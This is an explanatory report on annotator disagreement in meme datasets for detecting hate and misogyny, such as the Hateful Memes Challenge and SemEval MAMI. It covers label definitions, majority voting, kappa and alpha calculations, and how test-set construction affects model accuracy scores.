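# Annotator disagreement in hateful and misogynous meme datasets

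## What makes a meme hateful, and how is agreement about it measured?

In this report, a meme is an image with overlaid text, made to be shared. Most memes are jokes, but some attack people for their race, religion, sex or another trait, and platforms use software to find these. To build that software, researchers collect thousands of memes and ask people, called annotators, to label whether each one is hateful, misogynous or sexist. Developers then train the software on one part of the resulting dataset and test it on the rest.

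Annotators often label the same meme differently, but most datasets publish a single label, called the gold label. A system that predicts a different label is scored as wrong, even if a third of the annotators agreed with it. How much to trust the gold label depends partly on what the annotators had to judge and partly on how many of them agreed.

### How image and text combine into an insult

In *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, a dataset paper from Facebook AI, Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020) explain the difficulty with an invented meme that puts the sentence "love the way you smell today" over a photograph of a skunk. Neither the sentence nor the photograph is insulting on its own. The reader has to combine them and infer that "you" must stink like a skunk, so the compliment is sarcastic. Their second example puts "look how many people love you" over a tumbleweed.

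Changing either the picture or the text removes the insult. If roses replace the skunk, the compliment is sincere, and if the text becomes "skunks have a very particular smell", the picture merely illustrates a fact. Kiela and colleagues added many such altered copies, which they call benign confounders, so that a system could not succeed using only the words or only the picture. In their 2020 tests, where guessing would score 50 percent, a text-only model got about 63 percent right, image-only models got about 53 percent, and the best model using both got 69 percent, compared with 85 percent for people.

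Real memes work the same way. *SemEval-2022 Task 5* (Fersini, Gasparini and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition called MAMI (Multimedia Automatic Misogyny Identification), in which 65 teams built systems to find misogynous memes. One meme in the test set put a neutral sentence over a picture of a neutral object. Its sexual meaning came only from reading the sentence together with the object's shape, and only six of the 65 teams classified it correctly. Memes about violence often split their meaning between picture and text, such as a picture of a bruised woman with mild text, or one of men standing around with text that recommends beating women.

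Annotators also agree more when they see the whole item than when they see only part of it. For *MuSeD* (2025), a dataset of 400 Spanish videos, two teams of annotators judged whether the content was sexist. Their agreement rose from about 0.72 on the text alone to 0.83 and 0.85 on the full video, where 1 is perfect agreement. The result may not carry over fully to memes, because a speaker's voice and face may settle questions of tone that a still image leaves open.

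Combining a meme's image and text seems to take some effort. Arcos, Rosso and Gomis-Vicent (2026), in *Human-Centered Multimodal Fusion for Sexism Detection in Memes*, recorded how long viewers looked at a meme before responding. Viewers averaged 13.7 seconds for memes that were not sexist, 15.8 seconds for openly sexist ones and 17.6 seconds for memes that show sexism to condemn it. The spread within each group was around ten seconds, so the averages are a poor guide to any single meme. The viewers also knew that questions about the content would follow, which probably slowed them down.

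### Three definitions

The skunk meme is mean, but it is not hate speech under Kiela and colleagues' definition, because "you" could be anyone. If the text named a nationality instead, the same comparison with an animal would be an attack on a group. The exact boundary between mean and hateful depends on the definition annotators receive, and the main datasets use quite different definitions.

The Hateful Memes Challenge defines hate speech as a direct or indirect attack on people based on a characteristic such as race, religion, sex, sexual orientation or disability. An attack is violent or dehumanising speech, a statement of inferiority or a call for exclusion. Mocking a hate crime also counts.

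Fersini and colleagues told the MAMI annotators to label a meme misogynous if it describes an offensive, sexist or hateful scene, whether weak or strong, implicit or explicit, that targets a woman or a group of women. The misogyny can take the form of shaming, stereotypes, objectification or violence.

EXIST (sEXism Identification in Social neTworks) is a yearly competition in English and Spanish that added memes in 2024. Its organisers count a message as sexist if it is sexist itself, describes a sexist situation or criticises sexist behaviour (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues, 2024, *Overview of EXIST 2024*).

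A meme that ridicules an actress for her weight clearly fits the MAMI definition, which lists shaming a woman for her body. It is harder to label under the Hateful Memes definition, because body weight is not a protected characteristic and attacks on famous people are allowed unless they are based on one. A feminist meme that mocks a husband waiting for his dinner is sexist under the EXIST definition, and annotators record in a separate question that its author intended to condemn sexism. Under the MAMI definition the same meme is not misogynous, because it shows no hatred of women. Fersini and colleagues found that the memes misclassified by most of the competing systems included feminist memes, which their annotators had labelled not misogynous.

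"Misogynous" in one dataset and "sexist" in another are different labels, even if an ordinary reader would treat the words as near-synonyms. Text datasets also define their labels inconsistently. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 datasets of hateful text and found that 23 reported no definition, 71 borrowed an earlier one and 41 stated their own. According to *Using psychological theory to ground guidelines for the annotation of misogynistic language* (2026), inconsistent definitions make datasets incompatible, and classifiers trained on them behave differently. Wang and colleagues doubt that a complete definition is possible and ask researchers to document their own assumptions instead.

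### From several answers to one label

Once the definition is fixed, dataset organisers show each meme to several annotators, who answer separately. These are often crowd annotators, members of the public who label memes without special training, usually for pay. Under majority vote, the answer that most annotators gave becomes the gold label. MAMI had three annotators per meme and two possible answers, so there was always a majority of at least two votes.

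With an even number of annotators, there may be no majority. Six people labelled each EXIST meme, and on 614 of the 3,984 training memes analysed by Arcos and colleagues, about 15 percent, annotators split three to three on whether the meme was sexist. Plaza and colleagues leave tied memes out when they score systems against a single label. For *Multi3Hate*, a dataset that compares five countries, Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) recruited more annotators until one side had a majority. Where disagreement was severe, Kiela and colleagues used adjudication, in which an expert or a further annotator decides the label.

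How much power adjudication gives to one person depends on the number of annotators. When EXIST added videos, two trained students labelled each one, and according to EXIST 2025's *Why EXIST?*, the competition's web page, a member of the research team made the final decision whenever they differed. Two annotators who disagree leave no majority, so the gold label for every disputed video is one researcher's judgement.

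A hard label names one category, while a soft label gives the share of annotators who chose each category. If four of six annotators call a meme sexist, its hard label is "sexist" and its soft label is 0.67 sexist, 0.33 not sexist. If all six had called it sexist, the hard label would be the same but the soft label would be 1.00 sexist. The EXIST organisers use hard labels to score systems that give a single answer and soft labels to score systems that give probabilities. When annotators may choose several types of sexism for one meme, the shares for those types can add up to more than one.

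Datasets differ in how much detail they include about annotators' votes. Each row of the MAMI file contains the image name, the meme's text, and a 1 or 0 for misogynous and for each of the four types. A 1 can stand for either two or three votes, and the file doesn't show which. EXIST releases all six answers along with each annotator's gender, age group, education, ethnicity and country of residence. Researchers at the University of Milano-Bicocca collected labels from both experts and the public for the same memes. *Benchmark dataset of memes with text transcriptions* covers 800 memes in English, and the later *MAMITA* (Fersini, Gasparini and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,880 in Italian, with a pool of 232 crowd annotators.

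### Agreement corrected for chance

The percentage of cases in which two annotators give the same answer is a misleading measure of agreement when one answer is rare. Ron Artstein gives an example from biology, in which annotators look for statements that a gene has a new name. Only about 200 of more than 19,000 words belong to such statements. If two annotators each mark 200 words, with none in common, they still agree that 98 percent of the text is irrelevant. The same would happen with memes on a platform where one in a hundred is hateful.

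Kappa subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator is how far agreement exceeds chance, and the denominator is the largest possible value of that difference. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative when annotators agree less than expected by chance. In Artstein's example, kappa is just below zero.

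Suppose three annotators label ten memes as hateful or not. They all agree on six (the unanimous memes) and split two to one on the other four (the contested memes). *Clinical Scores in Veterinary Medicine* describes, for scoring cattle, a version of kappa for several annotators that counts how many pairs of annotators agree. Three annotators make three pairs. All three pairs agree on a unanimous meme and only one agrees on a contested meme, so observed agreement is (6 × 1 + 4 × 1/3) / 10 = 0.73.

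Chance agreement is the probability that two votes drawn at random from all thirty would match. If half the votes are "hateful" and half are "not hateful", chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, and kappa is (0.733 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.47. If 80 percent of the votes are "not hateful", chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and kappa is only (0.733 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.17.

| | Votes divided 50 to 50 | Votes divided 80 to 20 |
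|---|---|---|
| All three say hateful | 3 memes | 0 memes |
| Two of three say hateful | 2 memes | 2 memes |
| One of three says hateful | 2 memes | 2 memes |
| None says hateful | 3 memes | 6 memes |
| Observed agreement | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Kappa | 0.47 | 0.17 |

Annotators agreed equally often in both columns, but kappa is almost two thirds lower in the second. Statisticians call this the prevalence paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, which models two evaluators of equal skill, finds that the paradox becomes noticeable when about 60 percent of cases fall in one category. Some statisticians consider it a defect of kappa and prefer a coefficient called AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. On these ten memes, AC1 would rise from 0.47 in the first column to 0.61 in the second.

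For hateful memes, the low value is arguably more useful. With six unanimous memes, four contested ones and six hateful votes in all, the only possible arrangement is the one in the second column, where no meme has three hateful votes. Majority vote would still give two memes a hateful gold label, but changing one vote would overturn either label. The annotators agree well about what is harmless but hardly at all about what is hateful, which is what a moderation system has to learn.

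### Three coefficients, and why their values do not rank datasets

The pooled calculation above is Fleiss's kappa, which works for any number of annotators. Cohen's kappa compares two annotators and estimates chance agreement from how often each one uses each label. Suppose one annotator marks 50 of 100 memes as hateful and the other marks only 20, all of them among the first annotator's 50. They agree on 70 memes. Cohen's chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.50, which gives a kappa of 0.40. Fleiss's method pools their votes (35 percent hateful), which gives a chance agreement of 0.545 and a kappa of 0.34. Cohen's kappa is therefore higher when one annotator marks more memes as hateful than the other. Di Eugenio and Glass (2004) complained in *The Kappa Statistic* that researchers who annotate language had largely neglected the assumptions behind these calculations.

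Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Like Fleiss's kappa, it calculates what to expect by chance from the pooled votes, but it draws the second vote without putting the first one back, which matters only in small samples. For the ten memes, it gives 0.48 and 0.19 instead of 0.47 and 0.17. Its main advantage is flexibility. According to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, alpha can be used with missing answers, varying numbers of annotators, and ordered scales as well as plain categories. That suits a dataset like Multi3Hate, which added annotators when votes were tied and allowed "I don't know" as an answer.

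The published agreement values do not establish that hate is easier to recognise than misogyny, or misogyny than sexism. Kiela and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 68.4, or 0.684 on the usual scale. Fersini and colleagues report a Fleiss's kappa of 0.577 for misogynous against not misogynous. Bui and colleagues report alphas between 0.39 (Mexico) and 0.47 (United States), and Arcos and colleagues report a Fleiss's kappa of 0.282 for the EXIST memes.

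These are three different coefficients, calculated on different mixes of memes. Organisers control the mix. Bui and colleagues ran a preliminary round of labelling to balance hateful and harmless memes, and a balanced mix raises kappa. The number of categories also matters. When the MAMI annotators had to name the type of misogyny as well, kappa fell to 0.337, even though Fersini and colleagues gave partial credit for overlapping answers. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, favour such coefficients for many tasks but concede that they make the value even harder to interpret. The annotators also answered different questions, some after hours of training and some after reading a page of instructions.

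The verbal grades for the agreement scores do not help much. Kiela and colleagues call 0.684 "moderate", and Fersini and colleagues use the same word for 0.577. Both scores would be "fair to good" on a scale that *Inter-Rater Reliability of Collateral Status Assessment Based on CT Angiography* attributes to Fleiss.

Prevalence does not explain the low kappa of 0.282 for EXIST. Among the training memes that were not tied, 2,003 had a sexist majority and 1,367 did not, which suggests that the votes were fairly balanced and chance agreement was close to 50 percent. At that level of chance agreement, a kappa of 0.282 means that two annotators of the same meme gave the same answer only roughly 64 percent of the time.

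Kappa and alpha don't show who disagreed. If all three women who labelled a meme called it sexist and all three men said it was not, the coefficient would be the same as if the votes had split three to three at random. Distinguishing a systematic difference between groups from carelessness requires the individual answers, which few of the datasets below provide. The EXIST count comes from EXIST 2026's *Why EXIST?* and was taken after the organisers removed duplicates.

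| Dataset | Year | Language | Memes | Annotators per meme | What the authors published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes Challenge | 2020 | English | 10,000 | 3 or 5 (the paper gives both) | One hard label |
| Milano-Bicocca benchmark | 2021 | English | 800 | 3 experts, plus crowd annotators from a pool of 60 | Expert and crowd labels |
| MAMI | 2022 | English | 11,000 | 3 | One hard label, plus types of misogyny |
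| EXIST memes | 2024 | English, Spanish | 5,037 | 6 | Every annotator's answer, with demographic data |
| Multi3Hate | 2024 | English, German, Spanish, Hindi, Mandarin | 300 in each language | At least 5 per country | One majority label per country |
| MAMITA | 2025 | Italian | 1,880 | Experts, plus crowd annotators from a pool of 232 | Expert and crowd labels |

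## How did the Hateful Memes Challenge arrive at one label per meme?

The Hateful Memes Challenge publishes one hard label for each of its 10,000 memes. To produce these labels, Facebook AI trained its annotators on a single definition of hate speech, used majority vote where they mostly agreed, and passed the worst disagreements to more experienced annotators. If those annotators also disagreed, Facebook AI dropped the meme.

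### From a million images to 10,000 memes

Kiela and colleagues started with more than a million images posted in public Facebook groups in the United States. Removing duplicates and images that were not memes left 162,000. Annotators then checked that the text was in English and removed memes with nudity, child exploitation, calls to violence, or content about self-harm, terrorism or trafficking. They also removed memes with slurs, because a slur is hateful regardless of the image. About 46,000 memes remained.

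Memes with racial slurs are among the easiest hateful memes to label, so filtering them out probably left the dataset with a larger share of difficult cases than Facebook's users saw. The filter didn't catch everything, though. When Kiela and colleagues later sorted the hateful memes in the development set (500 memes set aside for tuning software), they classed 2 percent as slurs and almost 10 percent as violent speech.

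To avoid copyright problems, annotators rebuilt each meme on a licensed stock photograph from Getty Images. The new photograph had to preserve the meaning and intent of the original, and annotators discarded the meme if they couldn't find one that did. Somebody had therefore decided what each meme meant before anybody rated it. Memes that depend on one particular picture, such as a famous film still, were probably discarded more often than others. Annotators spent an average of 27 minutes on each meme in the final dataset.

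### How the ratings became labels

Annotators rated the rebuilt memes on a three-point scale, where 1 meant definitely hateful, 2 meant not sure and 3 meant definitely not hateful. If the ratings mostly agreed, the majority rating determined the label. If they disagreed severely, for example with two 1s and a 3, experienced hate speech annotators labelled the meme again, and Kiela and colleagues discarded it if they too disagreed.

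This is more careful than majority vote alone, which would have labelled a meme with two 1s and a 3 hateful without further discussion. But Kiela and colleagues do not explain what happened to a meme with two "not sure" ratings. The final label has no such category, so at some point these ratings were converted to "hateful" or "not hateful". Nor do they report how many memes went to the experts or how many they discarded. Without those numbers, readers cannot tell how many gold labels rest on an expert's decision, or how many of the most contested memes are missing.

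Training removed much of the disagreement before the rating started. The annotators, who worked for an outside annotation company, had four hours of training in recognising hate speech under the definition, then did three trial runs and received feedback on their answers. Through that feedback, an annotator who reads a meme differently from the trainers learns to answer as they would. Kiela and colleagues wanted a label that a moderator could act on, by taking the meme down or leaving it up. They considered a middle category for memes that are offensive but not hateful, but rejected it because the boundary would be unclear.

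The paper's account of the process is not entirely consistent. The first version, from May 2020, gives three ratings per meme throughout, while the revised version mentions both three and five. Kappa is 0.672 in the first version and 0.684 in the revised one. The paper calls this "moderate", following a scale that Mary McHugh published in 2012. It does not explain how a coefficient for two annotators was applied to three or more, or whether "not sure" counted as a separate answer. According to one passage, the same group of experts worked on every phase, but according to another, a different set of annotators rated the memes.

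### The labels of the benign confounders

In the last step, annotators made the benign confounders by changing as little of each hateful meme as they could. Their attempts also helped show whether the picture or the text was hateful by itself. If no new text would make a meme harmless, the picture was hateful by itself. If no new picture would make it harmless, the text was probably hateful by itself, unless the annotator had failed to find a suitable photograph. When only one part of a meme was hateful, it was nearly always the text.

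The test set has 1,000 memes. In 40 percent, the hate comes from combining picture and text, and in another 10 percent, the picture or the text is hateful on its own. Benign confounders make up 40 percent, and the remaining 10 percent are ordinary harmless memes.

Kiela and colleagues do not describe any further rating of the confounders, so the confounders' "not hateful" label seems to rest on the judgement of whoever made the change. Some readers might still find a hostile sentence about a religious group hostile after a bland photograph replaces the original. If so, up to two fifths of the test set may contain disagreements that nobody measured.

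Software also had trouble with these memes. *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (Lippe, Holla and colleagues, 2020) describes the system that came fourth in the competition built around the dataset. Its models did well on confounders that kept the picture and changed the text, but poorly on those that kept the text and changed the picture, probably because they relied mostly on the words.

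### What Facebook AI published about the annotators

Neither the paper nor its appendices give the annotators' gender, age, nationality or beliefs. The paper also has no datasheet, the document in which some dataset creators record who labelled the data and under what conditions. Only the annotators' training and their employer's line of business are known.

The published files do not include the individual ratings, so outside researchers cannot find out which memes were contested. According to Facebook AI's *The Hateful Memes Challenge README*, each entry contains the meme's text, the location of the image and a label of 0 or 1.

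Facebook AI admits in the same document that some of the training memes have the wrong label, and does not claim that all annotators would agree on any particular meme. It expects errors to be very rare in the development set and the first test set. It also stresses that it used neither Facebook's own annotators nor Facebook's hate speech policy. This seems to conflict with *Hateful Memes Challenge and data set*, a page the same laboratory published under its later name, Meta AI, which says the definition "mirrors Facebook's Community Standards". Perhaps the definition is worded like those standards, but the annotators did not work from the company's internal rules. In any case, a "hateful" label does not mean that Facebook would have removed the meme.

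### What "human accuracy" measures

Kiela and colleagues had new annotators label the test set and compared their labels with the gold labels. The two sets of labels matched 84.7 percent of the time, which the researchers call human accuracy.

However, the gold label also comes from people's ratings, so the 84.7 percent measures how often trained annotators agree with the adjudicated verdict of other trained annotators. On 1,000 memes, that leaves about 153 disagreements. In some of these the annotator presumably missed a reference or was careless, and in others the gold label was one of two defensible answers. The published data do not distinguish between these two kinds of disagreement.

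Kiela and colleagues also report that separate annotators labelled ten batches and that every batch scored between 83 and 87 percent. This range is surprisingly narrow. If each batch had been a tenth of the test set, labelled once, chance alone would typically have spread the scores over about 11 points. Each batch may have combined several people's answers, but they do not explain how the batches were formed.

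The figure also gives a rough idea of how many memes were contested. Suppose three annotators label a meme, and each has a 0.847 chance of matching the gold label, independently of the others. They are unanimous if all three match it or all three miss it:

0.847³ + 0.153³ = 0.608 + 0.004 = 0.61

On these assumptions, three annotators would agree unanimously on 61 percent of memes and disagree on 39 percent. Five annotators would agree unanimously on only 44 percent, so the estimate depends on whether the paper's "three" or its "five" is correct.

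The real share of unanimous memes is probably higher, because annotators' errors are not independent and cluster on certain memes. In an extreme case, every annotator matches the gold label on 70 percent of memes and tosses a coin on the other 30 percent. Each annotator then matches it on 85 percent of memes, which is almost exactly the reported figure. Three annotators, however, are unanimous on 77.5 percent, which is the 70 percent they all match plus a quarter of the rest, where their three coin tosses agree by chance.

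The reported kappa supports the higher number. If hateful and harmless ratings were about equally common, a kappa of 0.684 means that two annotators agreed on 84 percent of memes and three were unanimous on about 76 percent. If annotators had made errors independently, kappa would have been only about 0.48. The comparison is rough because kappa describes the original ratings, while the 84.7 percent comes from other annotators and a test set with many confounders. Still, one in four seems a better guess than two in five for the share of memes on which three annotators would disagree.

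### Later checks of the labels

In *Findings of the WOAH 5 Shared Task on Fine Grained Hateful Memes*, Mathias, Nie and colleagues (2021) had professional moderators relabel part of the dataset in more detail. Three moderators labelled each hateful meme with the group it attacked (by religion, race, sex, nationality or disability) and one or more of seven types of attack, including dehumanising a group, mocking it and inciting violence against it. Moderators could choose several answers to either question or "not sure", and a majority vote decided the final labels.

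Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 for the group attacked and 0.66 for the type of attack, the lowest value that Mathias and colleagues regard as usable. So moderators often disagree about the type of attack even when a meme has already been classed as hateful.

The moderators relabelled only the hateful memes, and every other meme received "none" automatically, so the relabelling could not catch hateful memes that the 2020 annotators had missed. Kiela and colleagues had already sorted the hateful memes in the same development set by target, so the two counts can be compared. They nearly match for religion, nationality and disability, but race accounts for 47 percent of the hateful memes in their count and 32 percent in the moderators' count. Definitions may explain part of this gap, since the 2020 category was "race or ethnicity", while the 2021 one covered only groups defined by physical characteristics.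 Majority vote also removes a target that only one moderator named.

Researchers disagree on how many memes in the first test set are hateful. The set was supposed to be exactly balanced, with 500 hateful memes, but Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *FBHM*, count 490, and Mathias and colleagues count 480. Mathias and colleagues do not explain their lower number. Some memes may have lost their hateful label because the moderators found no protected group in them. The differences are too small to change any conclusion about the dataset.

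*Cross-Modal Transfer from Memes to Videos* (Wang, Tan and Lee, 2025) provides the nearest thing to an outside check on the labels. Wang, Tan and Lee wanted to use the memes to train software that detects hateful videos, so they relabelled them to fit the definitions in two video datasets. A vision-language model labelled each meme, and human annotators with expertise in hate speech decided the cases where its answer differed from the gold label. Wang, Tan and Lee report that one of the video datasets, HateMM, uses the same definition of hate as the Hateful Memes Challenge. Some labels changed anyway, which they attribute partly to the subjectivity of the task.

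Their procedure cannot produce an error rate for the original labels. The human annotators saw only memes on which the model's prediction differed from the gold label, so wrong labels that matched the prediction went unnoticed. And a changed label may just mean that a second expert judged the meme differently from the first.

### When a model matches the label more often than people do

During the 2020 competition, two entries on the public leaderboard had already passed the human accuracy of 84.7 percent. VentureBeat's *AI still struggles to recognize hateful memes, but it's slowly improving* listed the top three accuracies as 83.4, 85.6 and 85.8 percent.

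The organisers decided the competition on a second, harder test set of 2,000 memes. Lippe and colleagues count 674 benign confounders in it that the organisers had selected because a model called VisualBERT got them wrong. Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) achieved the highest recent score on this set, 82.0 percent, up from 79.9, in *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection*. This score cannot be compared directly with the 84.7 percent that people achieved on the first test set, because the second set is harder and has a larger share of harmless memes. A system that always answers "not hateful" gets 62.5 percent right on the second set and about 51 percent on the first.

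Bhaskar and colleagues tested several models on the first set. They compared the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3 after ordinary training on the dataset and after an extra step that adjusts its internal activity using 500 of their own memes. Larger models may well score higher than any in the table.

| Who or what labelled the memes | Year | Test set | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained annotators (Kiela and colleagues) | 2020 | First | 84.7% |
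| GPT-5-mini, given no examples (Bhaskar and colleagues) | 2026 | First | 74.2% |
| Qwen-3, trained on the dataset (Bhaskar and colleagues) | 2026 | First | 74.8% |
| Qwen-3, with the extra step (Bhaskar and colleagues) | 2026 | First | 76.2% |
| Best model of Kmainasi and colleagues | 2026 | Second | 82.0% |

How to interpret a model's score of, say, 90 percent on the first set depends on why people miss 15 percent of the memes. If their errors are independent, a majority vote of three annotators will match the gold label on about 94 percent of memes, so the model would be more accurate than one annotator but less accurate than three. If people are guessing at random on the hard memes, three annotators do no better than one, and a model at 90 percent would be predicting how the original annotators and experts happened to decide. A model could do this because it learns from 8,500 gold labels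 and can pick up habits that four hours of training would not teach a person. But it would be imitating one group of annotators, and another group might have labeled the same memes differently.

Some training methods make this problem worse. Kmainasi and colleagues trained their model on step-by-step reasoning that GPT-4.1 wrote after being given each meme and its gold label. For a contested meme, the training data therefore contains an argument only for the gold label and no indication that annotators disagreed.

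A model can also score well with a poor grasp of the memes. Bhaskar and colleagues made 5,000 new memes in which each joke appears in ten versions, each with a different target group. After training on the Hateful Memes Challenge, Qwen-3 scored 74.8 percent on the old test but 54.8 percent on the new one. GPT-5-mini scored 58.4 percent. Always answering "hateful" would have scored 67 percent. Part of the drop may reflect a different labelling standard, because the four researchers who made the new memes also labelled them. Two of them agreed closely (a kappa of 0.84), but they had worked from the same 40-page guideline.

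Naming the target or the type of attack is harder still. *ExPO-HM* (2025) tested existing methods on the labels by Mathias and colleagues. For many categories, F1, a score that penalises both missed memes and false alarms, was below 50 percent. One method in the paper treated a meme as a joke about a kitchen appliance because it mentioned a "sandwich maker" that doubles as an ironing board. The phrase refers to a woman, so the gold label is hateful. The model was plainly wrong here, and its error does not reflect a difference of opinion.

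Models sometimes reach the gold label through a mistake. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o mini correctly classed a racist meme about Black children as hateful, but it based its explanation on a harmless stock phrase and ignored the line about a shooting range. LLaVA correctly classed a misogynistic meme as hateful because of a sentence that was not in the meme. An accuracy score would count both answers as correct. *Beyond Accuracy* tested four older, fairly small models, and all four classed a joke about a child with cancer as harmless.

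## How did the SemEval task on misogynous memes arrive at its labels?

SemEval is a yearly series of competitions for software that analyses language, and MAMI was one of its 2022 tasks. The MAMI organisers took a majority vote among three crowd annotators, with no adjudication, whereas Facebook AI had trained its annotators for hours and passed the worst disagreements to experts. Two years later, three of the organisers disclosed that every meme in the test set had a unanimous vote, which changes how the competition's scores should be interpreted.

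### Finding and labelling the memes

Fersini and colleagues took memes from Twitter, Reddit and meme sites such as 9GAG, Know Your Meme and Imgur, partly with scraping software and partly by hand. To find enough misogynous ones, they searched four kinds of places:

- threads of memes about women
- threads by or about people who call themselves anti-women or anti-feminist, including the website of MGTOW, a movement of men who avoid relationships with women
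- discussions of recent events involving famous women, such as Michelle Obama
- posts with keywords or hashtags like #girlfriend and #feminist

Many of the harmless memes presumably came from the same searches, so they are often about women too. Unlike Facebook AI, the organisers kept the original images, so annotators saw the celebrities and film stills in them.

After the organisers removed duplicates, annotators labelled 15,000 memes. The organisers released 11,000 of these, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for testing, and exactly half of each set is misogynous. They don't explain why they left out the other 4,000. They probably dropped some from the larger category to make the halves equal, but they may also have dropped some because annotators disagreed about them.

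The annotators saw one meme at a time and first decided whether it was misogynous. Under the guidelines, a meme about women was misogynous only if it represented something offensive, sexist or hateful against them. Annotators who answered yes then chose one or more of four types of misogyny and rated its strength as weak, medium or strong, using one to three stars.

| Type | Definition in the annotators' guidelines | Share of misogynous training memes | Share of misogynous test memes |
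|---|---|---|---|
| Shaming | Insults women for a characteristic of their body | 25% | 29% |
| Stereotype | Assigns women a fixed role, personality, domestic behaviour or view of women's rights | 56% | 70% |
| Objectification | Treats a woman as an object, usually by dwelling on her looks | 44% | 70% |
| Violence | Shows or alludes to physical or verbal violence against women | 19% | 31% |

The types of misogyny overlap. In one training meme, the speaker demands a sandwich and warns the "woman" not to make him repeat himself. Its gold labels are stereotype, objectification and violence.

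The main text of the paper defines shaming more broadly than the guidelines the annotators read. It includes "slut shaming" and insults about a woman's personality, while the guidelines mention only her body. An annotator who followed the guidelines closely would not have chosen shaming for a meme that mocks a woman's sexual history, although someone who had read only the main text would expect that label. The guidelines, which are in an appendix, are therefore the better source for what the type labels mean.

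Fleiss's kappa was 0.5767 for whether a meme was misogynous but only 0.3373 for the type of misogyny, even with partial credit for overlapping answers. For example, two annotators partly agreed if one chose stereotype and the other chose both stereotype and objectification.

Fersini and colleagues concluded that recognising misogyny is a "quite simple task for humans" but that naming its type is quite hard. The first conclusion seems too optimistic, because later counts from the same university show that the three annotators disagreed on more than a third of the training memes.

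### What the release leaves out

Before the annotators saw any memes, the organisers asked for their gender (female, male or unspecified), age range and country of birth. The published file contains only the combined labels and the text of each meme, without these details or the star ratings. The paper doesn't report how many annotators took part, how many were women or where they came from.

Without the annotators' gender, nobody outside the project can check whether two-to-one votes tended to split women from men. The star ratings would have helped distinguish between disagreements that produce the same published label. Suppose two annotators give a meme one star and the third calls it not misogynous. All three may see the same mild insult and differ only on whether it is bad enough to count. If the first two give it three stars, the third has either missed something or understood the meme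 completely differently.

The organisers do not seem to have released any of this since. In June 2025, the competition's official repository, MIND-Lab's *SemEval2022-Task 5*, offered the 11,000 memes to academic researchers on request, along with the scoring software and some baseline models. It did not mention individual answers, annotators' characteristics or star ratings. As of May 2025, Fersini and colleagues had not changed its files for more than two years. MIND-Lab's *From Explanation to Detection*, a repository for later work on disagreement, has new code but links to the same request form.

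Researchers at Milano-Bicocca evidently still have some of the missing information. In *From Explanation to Detection*, Rizzi, Rosso and Fersini (2024) added a yes-or-no label for whether all three annotators had given the same answer, so that they could look for words and objects that tend to appear in memes the annotators disagreed about.

That extra column would be enough to reconstruct the vote counts. A meme labelled misogynous got three votes for "misogynous" if the annotators were unanimous and two if they disagreed. A meme labelled "not misogynous" got none if they were unanimous and one if they disagreed. Anyone with both columns could therefore replace the hard labels with soft labels of 1, 0.67, 0.33 or 0. They could find the memes that divided annotators, but not who cast each vote. The Milano-Bicocca researchers did publish crowd labels for MAMITA, their later Italian dataset.

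### A test set without contested memes

According to a footnote by Rizzi and colleagues, the organisers built the test set only from memes on which all three annotators agreed. In the training set, annotators were unanimous on 65 percent of memes. The 2022 paper describes the test set as balanced between misogynous and harmless memes but does not mention that memes were selected for unanimous agreement.

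*Supervised and Semi-Supervised Methods for Energy-Efficient Multimodal Hate Detection*, Maqbool's doctoral thesis from the same university, gives a more exact count of 3,492 contested memes in the training set. It puts the number of unanimous memes at 6,208, but this must be a misprint for 6,508, since the two numbers should add up to 10,000. The corrected number also matches the 65 percent.

These counts make it possible to check the published kappa. With three annotators, a unanimous meme counts as full agreement and a contested one as a third. For the 11,000 released memes, observed agreement is therefore:

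(7,508 + 3,492 × 1/3) / 11,000 = 0.788

If half of all votes were "misogynous", chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is (0.788 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.577, which matches the published 0.5767. Using the rounded 65 percent instead of Maqbool's count gives 0.576. The training set alone gives 0.53.

| | Unanimous memes | Contested memes | Observed agreement | Kappa, if votes divide evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
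| Training set | 6,508 | 3,492 | 0.767 | 0.534 |
| Test set | 1,000 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Both together | 7,508 | 3,492 | 0.788 | 0.577 |

The organisers therefore seem to have calculated kappa on the training and test sets together. This inference assumes that the votes divided evenly. They did in the test set, where 500 memes have three "misogynous" votes and 500 have none. In the training set, the gold labels divide evenly but the votes might not. The assumption makes little difference to the result, however. In the most extreme case, all 3,492 contested memes would have the same gold label, about 61 percent of the votes would go one way, and kappa for both sets together would be 0.557.

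If the inference is right, the published kappa somewhat overstates agreement, since it includes 1,000 memes that the organisers selected because the annotators agreed on them. For the training memes, 0.53 is the better estimate. Agreement on all 15,000 labelled memes is unknown, and could be even lower if the organisers left out contested memes.

The misogynous memes in the test set also have more types, an average of 1.99 each compared with 1.45 in the training set. The unanimous votes explain part of this difference. Only annotators who called a meme misogynous chose its types, so if two of the three did, the meme has just two answers about its type. If a type needed two votes, as the paper implies, both of those annotators had to choose it, while any two of the three were enough on a unanimous meme.

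Suppose each annotator who calls a meme misogynous has a 63 percent chance of choosing objectification, independently of the others. Objectification would get at least two votes on 69 percent of unanimous misogynous memes, about the share in the test set, but on only 40 percent of contested ones. With 35 percent of memes contested, the share in the training set should be about 59 percent. It is actually 44 percent, so the voting rule explains less than half of the gap between the two sets. The misogyny in the test memes was probably also more blatant, which would fit with all three annotators having recognised it.

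For every meme in the test set, all annotators agreed on whether it was misogynous. They could still disagree about the type of misogyny, so many of the type labels may come from two-to-one votes.

### What a score on unanimous memes measures

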